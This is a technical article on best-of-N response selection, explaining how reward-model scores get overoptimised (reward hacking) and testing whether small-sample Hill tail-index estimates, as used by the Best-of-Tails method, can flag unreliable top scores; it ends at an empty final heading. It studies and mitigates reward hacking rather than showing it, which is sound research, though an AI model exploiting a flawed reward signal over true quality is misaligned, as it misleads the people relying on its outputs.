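# Tail-index estimates from small samples as a warning sign for unreliable rewards in best-of-N selection

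## Best-of-N selection, reward hacking and the tail index

Best-of-N selection is a method for getting better answers from a language model. The model writes N responses to one prompt, a second model scores them, and the user receives the response with the highest score. The scoring model, called a reward model, is a neural network usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict how much a person would like a new one. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method works with almost any language model and requires no extra training of that model. However, it uses computation to generate N − 1 responses that the user never sees.

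The proxy reward is the score a reward model gives a response. It stands in for true quality, such as whether a proof is correct, whether a program passes its tests or how helpful a reply is. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the gap between the two to a shortage of good human labels and the difficulty of quantifying goals such as safety. Proxy rewards also have no natural zero, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change which response wins.

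### Reward hacking

A larger N makes it more likely that the language model writes a good response, but also that the reward model overrates a bad one. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest estimate of an item's worth wins and tends to be too high. If all N responses were equally good, best-of-N selection would return the one the reward model overrated most. Reward hacking occurs when true quality falls while the proxy reward keeps rising under stronger selection, which in this method means a larger N.

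Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of the effect. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. The researchers then selected by proxy score and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, along a curve of the form

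R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output from what the model ordinarily writes, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Overshooting the peak can take many samples because d² grows only with the logarithm of N, from about 5.9 at N = 1,000 to 10 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then found that it also held at N = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the gold-and-proxy design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

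The same fall appears when quality is measured by correct answers to school mathematics problems instead of by a gold model, which is itself only a model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied best-of-N selection with N = 8,192 to a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on the GSM8K problem set. With one reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy was 5.6% below that of the model's unselected answers. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, it was 13.1% above. Whether reward hacking occurs therefore depends heavily on the reward model, and it may be uncommon. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model on public data, with 32 responses per prompt. In six pairings, the responses in the top eighth of scores were worse than average, and all six pairings involved the same set of programming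 problems.

### Why a larger N means the top scores

If a fraction u of the responses a model might write to a prompt have a proxy reward below some level, the best of N draws falls below that level only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. The selected response therefore comes from the top 1% of possible responses with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This probability is 1% for N = 1, 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and over 99% for N = 512.

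Gui and colleagues write the average true quality of the winner in the same terms:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at position u, and the factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's position. As N grows, this density concentrates near u = 1, so V(N) comes to depend only on Q near that end. V(N) never falls if Q rises all the way to u = 1, but if Q turns down near the top, V(N) falls once N is large enough.

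If a reward model is wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, a bound derived by Gui and colleagues limits the resulting change in the winner's average quality to 0.8% of the full quality range at N = 8 and 40% at N = 512. Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from 60,000 responses to one prompt. They set true quality equal to the proxy reward except at the top, where they made it decline as the proxy rose. When they altered only the top 5% in this way, a well-tuned cautious selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N selection from roughly N = 50 onward.

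### Order statistics and the extreme value index

The order statistics of a sample are its sorted values, written here from largest to smallest as X(1) ≥ X(2) ≥ … ≥ X(N). Best-of-N selection returns the response with score X(1). The largest scores come from the upper tail of the distribution, which is described by the probabilities P(X > x) for large x.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with tails, and it describes their shape with a single number, the extreme value index ξ. The number comes from a limit. Take a high threshold t and consider only the draws above it. For nearly all textbook distributions, as t moves up, the probability that such a draw exceeds t by more than y approaches

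(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. At ξ = 0 the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The same ξ governs the distribution of the largest of N draws when N is large, which is why Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, could build a theory of best-of-N selection on it. The sign of ξ separates three cases.

| Index | Upper tail | Example | Level that 1 draw in 100 exceeds | Level that 1 draw in 10,000 exceeds |
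|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Thins out as a power of x, without an upper limit | Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = x^(−2), ξ = 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| ξ = 0 | Thins out at an exponential type of rate | Standard normal distribution | 2.33 | 3.72 |
| ξ < 0 | Stops at a finite maximum | Uniform distribution between 0 and 1, ξ = −1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Taking a hundred times as many draws multiplies the typical record by ten in the Pareto example. It adds less than one and a half standard deviations in the normal example, and in the uniform example it can raise the record by no more than its remaining distance from 1.

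For a power-law tail, the reciprocal 1/ξ is the tail exponent, which equals 2 in the Pareto example. The literature uses "tail index" for both the extreme value index ξ and the tail exponent, and confusing them matters because a heavier tail has a larger ξ but a smaller exponent. An extreme value index of 2 describes a tail so heavy that the distribution has no finite mean, while a tail exponent of 2 describes a much lighter tail.

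### The Hill estimate

In 1975 the statistician Bruce Hill proposed what is still the best-known way to estimate a positive ξ from data. One chooses a tail count K, the number of largest values to use, and takes the next largest, X(K+1), as the threshold. The Hill estimate is the average log-ratio of the K largest values to that threshold:

ξ̂ = (1/K) · [ln(X(1)/X(K+1)) + ln(X(2)/X(K+1)) + … + ln(X(K)/X(K+1))].

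Taking the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential distribution with mean ξ. If P(X > x) = C·x^(−1/ξ) above the threshold t, then for a draw above t, the probability that ln(X/t) exceeds y is e^(−y/ξ). The average of ln(X/t) over the draws above t is therefore a natural estimate of ξ.

In an invented example, five scores are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1.5. With K = 3, the threshold is the fourth-largest score, 2. Dividing the top three scores by the threshold gives 5, 2 and 1.5. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.609, 0.693 and 0.405, and their average is 0.90. The estimated tail exponent is 1/0.90, or about 1.1. The lowest score is not used. If the top score were 5 instead of 10, the average would be 0.67 and the estimated exponent about 1.5.

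Every ratio in the formula is at least 1, so the Hill estimate cannot be negative. Scores from a normal or a uniform distribution also give a positive estimate, so a positive value is no evidence of a power-law tail. The estimate converges to the true ξ only if K grows without limit while K/N shrinks towards zero, but a few dozen scores for a prompt often leave K at four to eight.

### Why use the scores alone

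Best-of-N selection on a new prompt yields N proxy rewards but no measure of true quality. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know the N at which quality starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt.

Some methods find a safe N using labels, which give the true quality of a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best N from pairs of proxy and true rewards, and Gui and colleagues derive a cap on N from a labelled pool. Both methods are applied in advance to a whole task and do not adjust to individual prompts.

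One could instead be cautious everywhere. In the GSM8K experiment, Huang and colleagues also tested their own selection rule, which limits the influence of very high scores. With the weak reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strong one, it gained 12.4%, against 13.1% for plain best-of-N selection, a difference within the margin of error. Caution seems to sacrifice almost nothing on these figures, but the researchers reported the rule at its best setting, and finding that setting required the correct answers. In robot control, the best setting also depends on the circumstances. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports tests of a softer rule that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, and no single degree of softness was best on both performance measures under every type of error.

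So the degree of caution has to come from somewhere, and when the answer is due only the scores are available. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, take it from a Hill estimate on each prompt's own scores. Yano and colleagues take another route to a warning without labels. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stop sampling early if the other has the larger spread. The stopping point is

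n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)],

and no stop occurs before 32 responses. On problem sets where one reward model led to reward hacking, the rule beat plain best-of-N selection. The exponential makes it touchy, however. With means one point apart, n* is about 23 if the spreads differ by 0.4 and about 259 if they differ by 0.3, and 32 scores do not fix a difference in spreads that finely.

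### Four demands on a warning

A tail estimate could fail as a warning in four separate ways, and success on one count says little about the others.

Tail-index estimates from repeated draws should agree. Suppose a language model writes two sets of 32 responses to the same prompt, and the same reward model scores both. The scores come from the same distribution, so ξ is the same for both sets. If the estimate from one set leads to cautious selection and the estimate from the other does not, the difference is due to chance.

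The estimate also needs an accurate margin of error. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true ξ in about 90 of 100 repetitions, and an estimate whose intervals do so is calibrated. Close agreement between repetitions doesn't ensure calibration, because a formula can return nearly the same wrong value every time with a narrow interval around it. Even a very noisy estimate can be calibrated if its intervals are wide enough.

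A warning for individual prompts must distinguish prompts whose tails differ, so estimates need to vary more between prompts than between repeated draws on the same prompt. Consistency alone is not enough, because a rule that returned 0.5 for every prompt would give perfectly consistent results and be useless. Prompts may also have similar ξ, in which case one fixed degree of caution would work as well as estimating ξ for each prompt.

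Finally, for the warning to work, a high estimate of ξ has to coincide with untrustworthy top scores. Even an exact ξ describes only the score tail (the upper tail of the proxy rewards), but the danger comes from the error tail (the upper tail of proxy reward minus true quality). A few responses may score far above the rest because they are far better. Checking whether a high ξ coincides with untrustworthy scores requires prompts with known answers, such as mathematics problems, although the warning itself doesn't use them.

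## How Best-of-Tails turns a tail estimate into a selection rule

Best-of-Tails draws one of the N responses at random, whereas standard best-of-N selection returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A response's chance of being drawn rises with its proxy reward, and a tail estimate from the same prompt's scores determines how steeply. Hsu and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase published the method in March 2026.

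### The algorithm

Once the reward model has scored the N responses, the algorithm divides each score by the largest possible reward, so that every proxy reward r lies between 0 and 1, and sorts the results. It then computes

κ = (1/K) · [ln((1 − r(K+1))/(1 − r(1))) + … + ln((1 − r(K+1))/(1 − r(K)))].

The endpoint gap, 1 − r, is a response's distance from a perfect score. Its reciprocal grows without limit as r approaches 1, which gives the Hill formula the unbounded variable it needs. Although the reward cannot exceed 1, its tail counts as "heavy", with a large κ, when the best few responses come much closer to a perfect score than the threshold response does.

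Suppose that N = 16 and K = 4, and that the five highest rewards are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. Their gaps from the endpoint of 1 are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, where the last is the gap at the threshold. Dividing 0.30 by each of the other gaps gives 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.59, so κ is 0.59. If the best response had scored 0.97 instead of 0.90, κ would be 0.90.

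The next step converts κ into a number between 1 and 2:

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0).

The constant κ0, called the pivot, is the value of κ at which α equals 1.5. Only the ratio of κ to κ0 affects α, so an error that doubled both κ0 and every prompt's κ would leave α unchanged. With a pivot of 0.59, the two versions of the example give α = 1.5 and α = 1.6.

Finally, each response receives the weight

w = [1 + (α − 1)·r/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

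and the algorithm draws one response with probability proportional to its weight. The temperature λ is a second constant, the same for all prompts. A smaller λ favours high rewards more strongly.

### Exponential and linear weights

As α approaches 1, the weight approaches e^(r/λ). Drawing a response with these weights is soft best-of-N selection, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced. It becomes ordinary best-of-N selection as the temperature λ falls to zero and a uniform random draw as λ grows. With many samples, its output approaches the distribution that has the highest average proxy reward for a given Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's ordinary output. The guarantee on how closely it approaches that distribution is weak for small samples and low temperatures. With 32 responses and rewards between 0 and 1, it ensures a divergence of at most 0.1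 from that distribution only if λ is at least 0.38.

A well-chosen temperature can help a lot where reward hacking occurs. Gui and colleagues ran soft best-of-N selection on the ranks of 32 scores, choosing the temperature on one half of the labelled data and testing on the other. In the six pairings of task and reward model whose top scores were worse than average, accuracy was 9.2 percentage points higher than with best-of-N selection. Across all 65 pairings, the gain was 0.7 points, within the margin of error. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a modest benefit in robot control, in tests with 75 candidates.

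At α = 2 the weight is 1 + r/λ, a straight line. Hsu and colleagues identify this end with inference-time pessimism, the cautious rule that Huang and colleagues tested on GSM8K. That rule maximises the average proxy reward minus a penalty, β times the chi-squared divergence from the model's ordinary output. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each response's probability, so it punishes large increases for rare responses much more than Kullback–Leibler divergence does. The best weights under this penalty are

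w = max(0, (r − t)/β),

where the threshold t makes the weights average 1. Huang and colleagues proved that, with β well chosen, the loss of true quality is within a constant factor of the smallest that any method can guarantee. For any fixed β, the guarantee also holds however large N becomes. No choice of temperature gives exponential weights an equally strong guarantee. The rule's advantage over best-of-N selection is still under study: Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, re-examine the claim that best-of-N selection is statistically suboptimal.

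Hsu and colleagues connect the two ends through the Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties that includes Kullback–Leibler divergence as α approaches 1 and chi-squared divergence at α = 2. Before applying the formula, the exact solution subtracts from every reward a constant threshold, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Their published algorithm omits the threshold and instead divides the weights by their sum. The two procedures agree for exponential weights (the limit as α approaches 1), because subtracting a constant from every reward then scales all the weights equally, but they differ for any larger α.

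The table gives the chance of selection for five invented responses, with λ = β = 0.1.

| Rule | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-N (α → 1) | 86% | 12% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.1 | 69% | 23% | 6% | 2% | under 1% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 1.5 | 42% | 28% | 17% | 9% | 3% |
| Best-of-Tails, α = 2 | 33% | 27% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
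| Inference-time pessimism with its threshold | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original pessimistic rule discards the three worst responses, while the version without a threshold selects one of them 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature doesn't fix this, because the weights at α = 2 become proportional to r as λ falls to zero, which gives the best response only a 36% chance of being selected. With the threshold, the rule always selects the best response once β is 0.04 or less.

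The difference grows with N. If 1,024 rewards average 0.5, then at α = 1.5 or above no response can have more than four times the average weight, whatever the temperature, so the published rule would select even a response with a perfect score less than 0.4% of the time. For such prompts the rule is close to a random draw, and extra responses hardly improve the result.

The table also shows that α = 1.5 behaves much more like the cautious end of the range than its position halfway between 1 and 2 suggests. A prompt reaches α = 1.1 only if its κ is one-ninth of the pivot. Near the pivot, κ has little influence. In the five-response example, raising κ from half the pivot to twice the pivot lowers the best response's chance of being selected only from 49% to 38%. Noise in κ therefore does limited damage in this range, though estimating κ accurately also has limited benefit.

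### The regret argument

Hsu and colleagues justify the link between κ and caution with an upper bound on regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with an ideal selection rule. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the weights, the bound is

2·exp(−N·E[w]/max w) + ε·√E[w²]/E[w] − Δ,

where E denotes an average over the responses the model ordinarily writes. The first term covers the error from having only N samples. In the second, ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy reward and true quality. The factor multiplying it, called the distortion, equals 1 when all weights are equal and grows as the weight concentrates on fewer responses. It limits how much the reward model's errors can mislead the selection. The last term, Δ, is the gain in average proxy reward.

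The comparison of the two ends relies on the assumption that the endpoint gap U = 1 − r satisfies P(U ≤ u) = u^(1/κ) over the whole range from 0 to 1. κ then describes the entire reward distribution, not just its tail. The average reward is κ/(κ + 1), which is 0.09 for κ = 0.1 and 0.91 for κ = 10.

For large κ, Hsu and colleagues approximate the distortion as 1 + 1/(4λ²κ) with exponential weights and 1 + 1/(4(λ + 1)²κ) with linear ones. At λ = 0.1, the excess over 1 is 25/κ with exponential weights and 0.21/κ with linear ones. Exponential weights therefore look dangerous when κ is large, and more so at low temperatures. For small κ, the approximate distortion is the same under both rules, and the approximate gain is slightly larger with exponential weights. Hsu and colleagues conclude that α should rise with κ.

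The approximation for large κ contains an error because it expands the exponential in powers of U and keeps only the first two. Under the assumed distribution, the average of U^m is 1/(mκ + 1), so the averages of all the powers shrink roughly as 1/κ, and the discarded terms matter as much as the retained ones. At κ = 10 and λ = 0.1, the formula gives a distortion of 3.5 for exponential weights, while direct integration gives 1.11.

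Direct integration at λ = 0.1 gives the following values. The last column is the reward model error ε above which linear weights have the better bound. It ignores the sampling term, which vanishes as N grows.

| κ | Distortion, exponential weights | Distortion, linear weights | Extra gain from exponential weights | Linear weights better if ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.02 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
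| 1 | 2.24 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Over this range, the case for caution weakens as κ rises, because more responses lie near the maximum. The algorithm is built on the opposite assumption. At κ = 10, 79% of responses lie within 0.1 of a perfect score, so a rule that favours the top still chooses among most of them. That share falls to 10% at κ = 1 and to one in ten billion at κ = 0.1. When κ is small, favouring the top means relying on a very small fraction of the responses, where an error in the reward model can do the most harm.

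A high κ could still be a good reason for caution if reward models made larger errors on high-κ prompts. In the regret argument, ε is a fixed number unrelated to κ, so the argument can't show whether this happens. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

### The experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | Measure of true quality |
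|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 1,319 | Correct answer |
| MMLU, college mathematics and chemistry | About 100 in each subject | Correct choice |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 512 | Correct answer |
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended requests | 805 | Score from another reward model, Alpaca-RM |

The language models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B generated responses to the first three prompt sets, and a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated responses to AlpacaFarm. Four reward models, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the proxy rewards. In total, there were 40 combinations of prompt set, language model and reward model.

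For each prompt, the researchers generated a pool of 4,096 responses, or 12,600 on AlpacaFarm. They drew samples from the pool, doubling N from 1 to 1,024, and averaged the results over 10 trials. They used a tail count of K = √N and set the pivot κ0 to the median κ across prompts. Averaging over trials reduces the random error from drawing responses, but not the error from the choice of questions. With about 200 MMLU questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

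The results are curves of true quality against proxy reward as N grows. True quality rises at first under every method, but at larger N, best-of-N selection and its soft version often lead to reward hacking. The pessimistic rule avoids reward hacking but soon stops improving. Best-of-Tails also avoids it and reaches a higher peak than the pessimistic rule.

Hsu and colleagues single out three combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. On MATH, with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, Best-of-Tails beat all the other methods. On MMLU, with Llama-3-3B and the Llama reward model, it matched best-of-N selection. On GSM8K, with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma reward model, it behaved like the pessimistic rule. Because nobody knows in advance which fixed rule will work better, a method that matches the better one would be useful even if it seldom beat both.

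It is hard to credit the tail estimate with this success, for two reasons. First, the proofs use 1 + r/λ as the pessimistic rule, without the threshold. If the experiments did too, Best-of-Tails was compared with a weaker method than the one Huang and colleagues designed, which nearly equalled best-of-N selection on GSM8K when the reward model was good. Second, it is unclear how Best-of-Tails could match best-of-N selection with the published weights. Setting the pivot to the median puts half the prompts at α = 1.5 or above, where selection from 1,024 responses is nearly random if rewards average about 0.5. The experiments may have used some form of threshold that the published algorithm omits.

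The comparison also lacks a test with one intermediate α for every prompt. Its fixed rules sit at the two extremes, so a constant α of, say, 1.2 might have done as well as an α that varies with κ. An equally direct test would have been to assign each prompt the κ of another prompt. If the results stayed the same, the estimates would contain no useful information about individual prompts.

The additional experiments instead varied the two constants, λ and κ0, on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the largest reward model. Raising λ from 0.001 to 1 made all the rules behave alike. With λ = 0.01, raising κ0 from 0.001 to 5 moved Best-of-Tails from the cautious extreme to the optimistic one, and a pivot near the median worked best. An intermediate degree of caution was therefore better than either extreme, but these experiments do not show that the right degree differs between prompts.

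There is little independent evidence on Best-of-Tails. Gui and colleagues (October 2026) could not make a controlled comparison with it because their public data lacked the required scaling of rewards to a known maximum.

### What the results say about small samples

Most of this evidence comes from large samples. Both experiments on the constants used N = 1,024. The plot offered as evidence that prompts differ also used N = 1,024, and it shows κ ranging from light to heavy tails across 500 AlpacaFarm prompts. K is 32 at this sample size, compared with four to eight for a few dozen responses.

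The main curves include small samples, but they provide little evidence about whether κ works as a warning there, because true quality was still rising under every method and there was little reward hacking to prevent. Testing κ on a few dozen responses would require a reward model bad enough to do harm at that size. Eurus-RM-7B is one example. In the code-generation data of Gui and colleagues, selection with this model was most accurate with two responses and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32.

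Hsu and colleagues list among their method's limitations that the Hill estimate can have high variance below 50 responses, which may make α noisy. They add that the formula for α is a heuristic and that rewards falling into several clusters can distort the estimate. In an appendix, they argue more confidently that about 50 responses are enough to move α towards the correct end of its range, because the algorithm needs only a rough division into heavy and light tails.

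The appendix relies on a standard result that for large K the Hill estimate has a standard error of about κ/√K, and it includes no simulation at N = 50. Because Hsu and colleagues set K to √N, this error shrinks only as N^(−1/4), which is slower than the N^(−2/5) typical of methods that estimate a whole distribution. They describe the Hill estimate's rate as the faster of the two because they compare a rate in K with a rate in N. At N = 50 the estimate uses about seven values, and halving its error would take 800 responses.

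## How far the estimate moves by chance

The standard error κ/√K is an approximation for large K, and seven tail values is a small sample. The exact distribution of the Hill estimate is known for every K if the draws are independent and their tail follows an exact power law, P(X > x) = C·x^(−1/ξ), above the threshold. No case is more favourable to the estimate, because real scores can add bias to the chance error. Hsu and colleagues also assume this case in their regret argument, where the reciprocal of the endpoint gap has an exact power-law tail with ξ = κ.

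### The gamma law

Suppose that the threshold X(K+1) has some particular value t. The K larger values, taken in no particular order, are then independent draws from the part of the distribution above t. Because the logarithms of their ratios to t are exponential under a power law, the Hill estimate is the average of K independent exponential variables with mean ξ. Since this holds for every t, it also holds when t is random. Dividing by ξ gives

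K·ξ̂/ξ = E₁ + E₂ + … + E_K,

where each E is an independent exponential variable with mean 1. Such a sum has a gamma distribution with shape K, whose density is x^(K−1)·e^(−x)/(K−1)!. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, give this law for exact power laws. Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, extend its use to all distributions with a power-law type of tail, where the estimate equals the same gamma variable times ξ plus a bias.

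The gamma distribution has mean K and variance K, so the estimate is right on average and its standard deviation is exactly ξ/√K. The distribution of ξ̂/ξ depends on K alone, so a larger N reduces the chance error only if K also increases.

The table applies the law to Best-of-Tails, with K equal to √N rounded down. The last column is for a prompt whose true κ equals the pivot κ0, so the correct α is 1.5.

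| N | K | Standard deviation, as a share of the true value | 95% range of estimate ÷ truth | 95% range of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.19 | 1.21 to 1.69 |
| 32 | 5 | 45% | 0.32 to 2.05 | 1.25 to 1.67 |
| 50 | 7 | 38% | 0.40 to 1.87 | 1.29 to 1.65 |
| 64 | 8 | 35% | 0.43 to 1.80 | 1.30 to 1.64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 18% | 0.68 to 1.38 | 1.41 to 1.58 |

Doubling the number of responses from 32 to 64 adds only three tail values and hardly narrows the range. Hsu and colleagues also mention setting K to 5–10% of N. At N = 50 that gives two to five tail values, and with two the estimate can range from 0.12 to 2.79 times the true value.

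For two sets of 32 responses to the same prompt, the larger κ is at least 1.55 times the smaller in half of all pairs and more than 3.7 times the smaller in one pair out of twenty.

Keeping the error within 20% of the true value in 95 cases out of 100 takes about 96 tail values, which means more than 9,000 responses when K = √N. Lederer and colleagues allow a larger error in their rule for choosing K. They consider only values of K that keep the chance error below half the true value with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, K must be at least 21, which takes at least 441 responses when K = √N.

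### The effect on selection

The formula for α dampens the error in the estimate. At N = 50, the largest estimate in the 95% range is more than four times the smallest, but α moves only between 1.29 and 1.65. In the earlier example with five responses and λ = 0.1, the best response would have a 52% chance of selection at α = 1.29 and a 39% chance at α = 1.65. The difference is noticeable for a prompt that should always get the same treatment, but the rule remains cautious at both values.

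Chance error is a bigger problem for the idea that prompts need different treatment. With the pivot at the median estimate, half the prompts get an α above 1.5 even if every prompt has the same true κ. With 500 identical prompts and 50 responses to each, the largest estimate would typically be about eleven times the smallest, and with 1,024 responses to each, about three times. Widely varying estimates are therefore evidence of real differences between prompts only if they vary more than this. Hsu and colleagues plot their estimates without showing the spread that chance alone would produce.

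### Telling heavy tails from light ones

Hsu and colleagues claim that about 50 responses suffice. A fair test of this claim should require only that prompts with κ above the pivot κ0 get an α above 1.5 and that the others get one below, even if the estimates of κ are inaccurate. For a prompt with κ = 2κ0, for example, α falls below 1.5 if the estimate of κ is less than half the true value. Under the gamma law, the probability of this error is the probability that a gamma variable with shape K is less than K/2.

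The next table gives the chance that α falls on the wrong side of 1.5. It treats the pivot as a known constant.

| N | K | True κ is half the pivot | 1.25 times the pivot | Twice the pivot | Four times the pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 4.2% | 40% | 14% | 1.9% |
| 32 | 5 | 2.9% | 37% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 7 | 1.4% | 33% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 8 | 1.0% | 31% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,024 | 32 | under 0.1% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

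The claim holds for large differences. At N = 50, a prompt whose κ is twice the pivot gets an α on the correct side more than nine times out of ten, and even an estimate from 16 responses rarely misses a fourfold difference. But for a prompt only 25% above the pivot, a third of the estimates at N = 50 fall on the wrong side. These errors also do the least harm, because the correct α is 1.56, close to the value at the pivot.

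At N = 50, the estimate misses a κ of twice the pivot 6.5% of the time, but it raises a false alarm for a κ of half the pivot only 1.4% of the time. Missed alarms are usually the worse error in a warning system. The asymmetry arises because an exponential variable is often a small fraction of its mean, and an average of seven of them keeps some of this tendency.

The rule's overall accuracy depends on how much the true κ varies across prompts. Suppose the logarithm of κ is normally distributed across prompts, with about two-thirds of prompts within a factor of two of the median. The rule would then misclassify about one prompt in six at N = 50. If prompts differed less, the share would be higher. These figures assume an exact power law, so they describe the best performance to expect from this estimator with this K.

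### Why the usual confidence interval fails

A user who knew how uncertain κ was could ignore a warning that rested on too little data. The conventional 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96·ξ̂/√K. It assumes that the gamma distribution is close to normal, which is true only for large K. It also uses the estimate in place of the unknown ξ to calculate the standard error, so when the estimate is too low, the standard error is too small, and the interval is both too low and too narrow.

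In the ideal case of an exact power law, the conventional interval contains the true value 85% of the time at K = 4, 89% at K = 7 and 93% at K = 32. When it misses at K = 7, it almost always lies entirely below the true value. This is the error that matters most here, because it makes a heavy tail look safely light. *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) reports "very poor coverage probability" for the conventional interval in simulations with small K.

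*Adjusted Empirical Likelihood Method for the Tail Index of A Heavy-Tailed Distribution* (2019) therefore uses a different interval, which leaves the true ξ in the standard error and solves for it:

ξ̂/(1 + 1.96/√K) to ξ̂/(1 − 1.96/√K).

At K = 7, this interval runs from 0.57 to 3.9 times the estimate and contains the true value 96% of the time under an exact power law. With three or fewer tail values, it has no upper limit. The gamma law gives a shorter interval with exactly 95% coverage, found by dividing the estimate by the two ends of the range in the first table. At K = 7, this shorter interval runs from 0.54 to 2.5 times the estimate.

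The example from the previous section had 16 responses, four tail values and an estimated κ of 0.59. The conventional interval for κ is 0.01 to 1.18, and the gamma interval is 0.27 to 2.2. Raising the best reward from 0.90 to 0.97 raised the estimate to 0.90, which is well inside both intervals. With a pivot of 0.59, the gamma interval for κ corresponds to an α from 1.31 to 1.79.

Intervals can therefore be calibrated at small K, at least for exact power laws, but they are often too wide to show whether κ is above or below the pivot. The bias-corrected intervals in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) may also include negative values when the sample is small, although the method assumes that ξ is positive.

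### Fixed-k inference

Most theory about tail estimates lets K grow without limit as N grows, so that averages converge and normal approximations apply. Müller and Wang (2017), in *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference about Tail Properties*, argue that extreme value theory may describe only a few of the largest values in a small sample. They instead keep K constant as N grows, an approach they call fixed-k inference.

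The method works with the joint distribution of the K largest values. After one subtracts a suitable constant and divides by another, this distribution approaches a limit as N grows. Sasaki and Wang (2019), in *Fixed-k Inference for Conditional Extremal Quantiles*, write its density as

G(v_K) · [g(v₁)/G(v₁)] · … · [g(v_K)/G(v_K)], with v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_K.

Here G(v) = exp(−(1 + ξv)^(−1/ξ)) is the limiting distribution of the largest value when ξ is not zero, and g is its derivative. The two constants are unknown in practice, but they don't affect quantities that stay the same when all scores are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive factor. One such quantity is the gap between the top two scores divided by the gap between the highest and lowest of the K. The distribution of these quantities depends only on ξ, so a confidence interval for ξ consists of all values under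 which the observed pattern of gaps would not be too improbable.

Müller and Wang built intervals for high quantiles and for the average size of extreme values, and applied them to hurricanes in the mainland United States. In their simulations with small samples, the intervals had excellent coverage. Wang and Xiao (2019), in *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, extended the approach to ξ, for data such as surveys with the highest incomes hidden. They recommend the normal approximation only for 250 or more tail values. A sample of 3,676 men supplied about 180, which is too few by this standard. With K = √N, a prompt would need 62,500 responses to supply 250 tail values.

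Fixed-k intervals are wide partly because they rest on fewer assumptions. The Hill estimate assumes that the power law starts from a known zero point, so only ξ is unknown. If the tail's scale is also unknown, the formulas of Wang and Xiao imply a standard deviation of (1 + ξ)/√K instead of ξ/√K when no values are hidden. For ξ = 0.5 and K = 7, that is 0.57 instead of 0.19. The formula is an approximation for large K, but it indicates that seven values can be too few to determine even the sign of ξ.

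The approach also gives up consistency, so the estimate no longer approaches the true value as N grows. With seven tail values from an exact power law, the Hill estimate falls between 0.40 and 1.87 times the true value, whether the values come from 50 responses or 50 million. A larger N still helps because the seven largest values then follow the limiting distribution more closely. At N = 50 they may fit it poorly, and even a fixed-k interval can then miss its stated coverage.

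### What no estimator can do

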